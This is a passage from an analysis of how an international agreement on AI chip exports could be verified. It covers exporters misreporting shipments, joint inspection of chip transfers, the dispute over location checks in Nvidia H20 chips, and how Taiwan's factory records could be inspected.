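A nuclear exporter often has little to gain from misreporting a sale, but an exporting state in an agreement between rival AI powers might gain a great deal. Arland could report 10,000 chips, ship 9,850 and keep 150 for a secret project. The records would then look the same as in the worked example, and Bessia would have to account for 150 chips it never received. Arland could also leave out sales to an ally, which would go unnoticed if the ally left them out too.

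The agency should treat the exporter's list as one party's claim. Inspectors from both sides could watch the chips being packed, count them and seal the crates, as the IAEA sometimes does with uranium. The draft treaty would let inspectors observe transfers, and the American and Chinese governments would each do their own verification alongside the joint body's.

An importer that distrusts the exporter would also distrust the exporter's technology. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Nvidia denied that the chips had such a back door. CSIS warns that the more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more room foreign competitors will have. If only American engineers could examine the location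 checks, China would have good reason to reject the results, so both countries would need to test the design.

Factory records from a third party would help settle such disputes, but most of those records are in Taiwan. China claims the island as its territory, and Taiwan could not easily join a treaty as a state. Scher's team suggest following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the Agency and the United States. China might not trust a similar arrangement for chips if the United States were the only other government involved. Chinese inspectors would probably need to see the factory records too, and Taiwan would have to agree to let them in.
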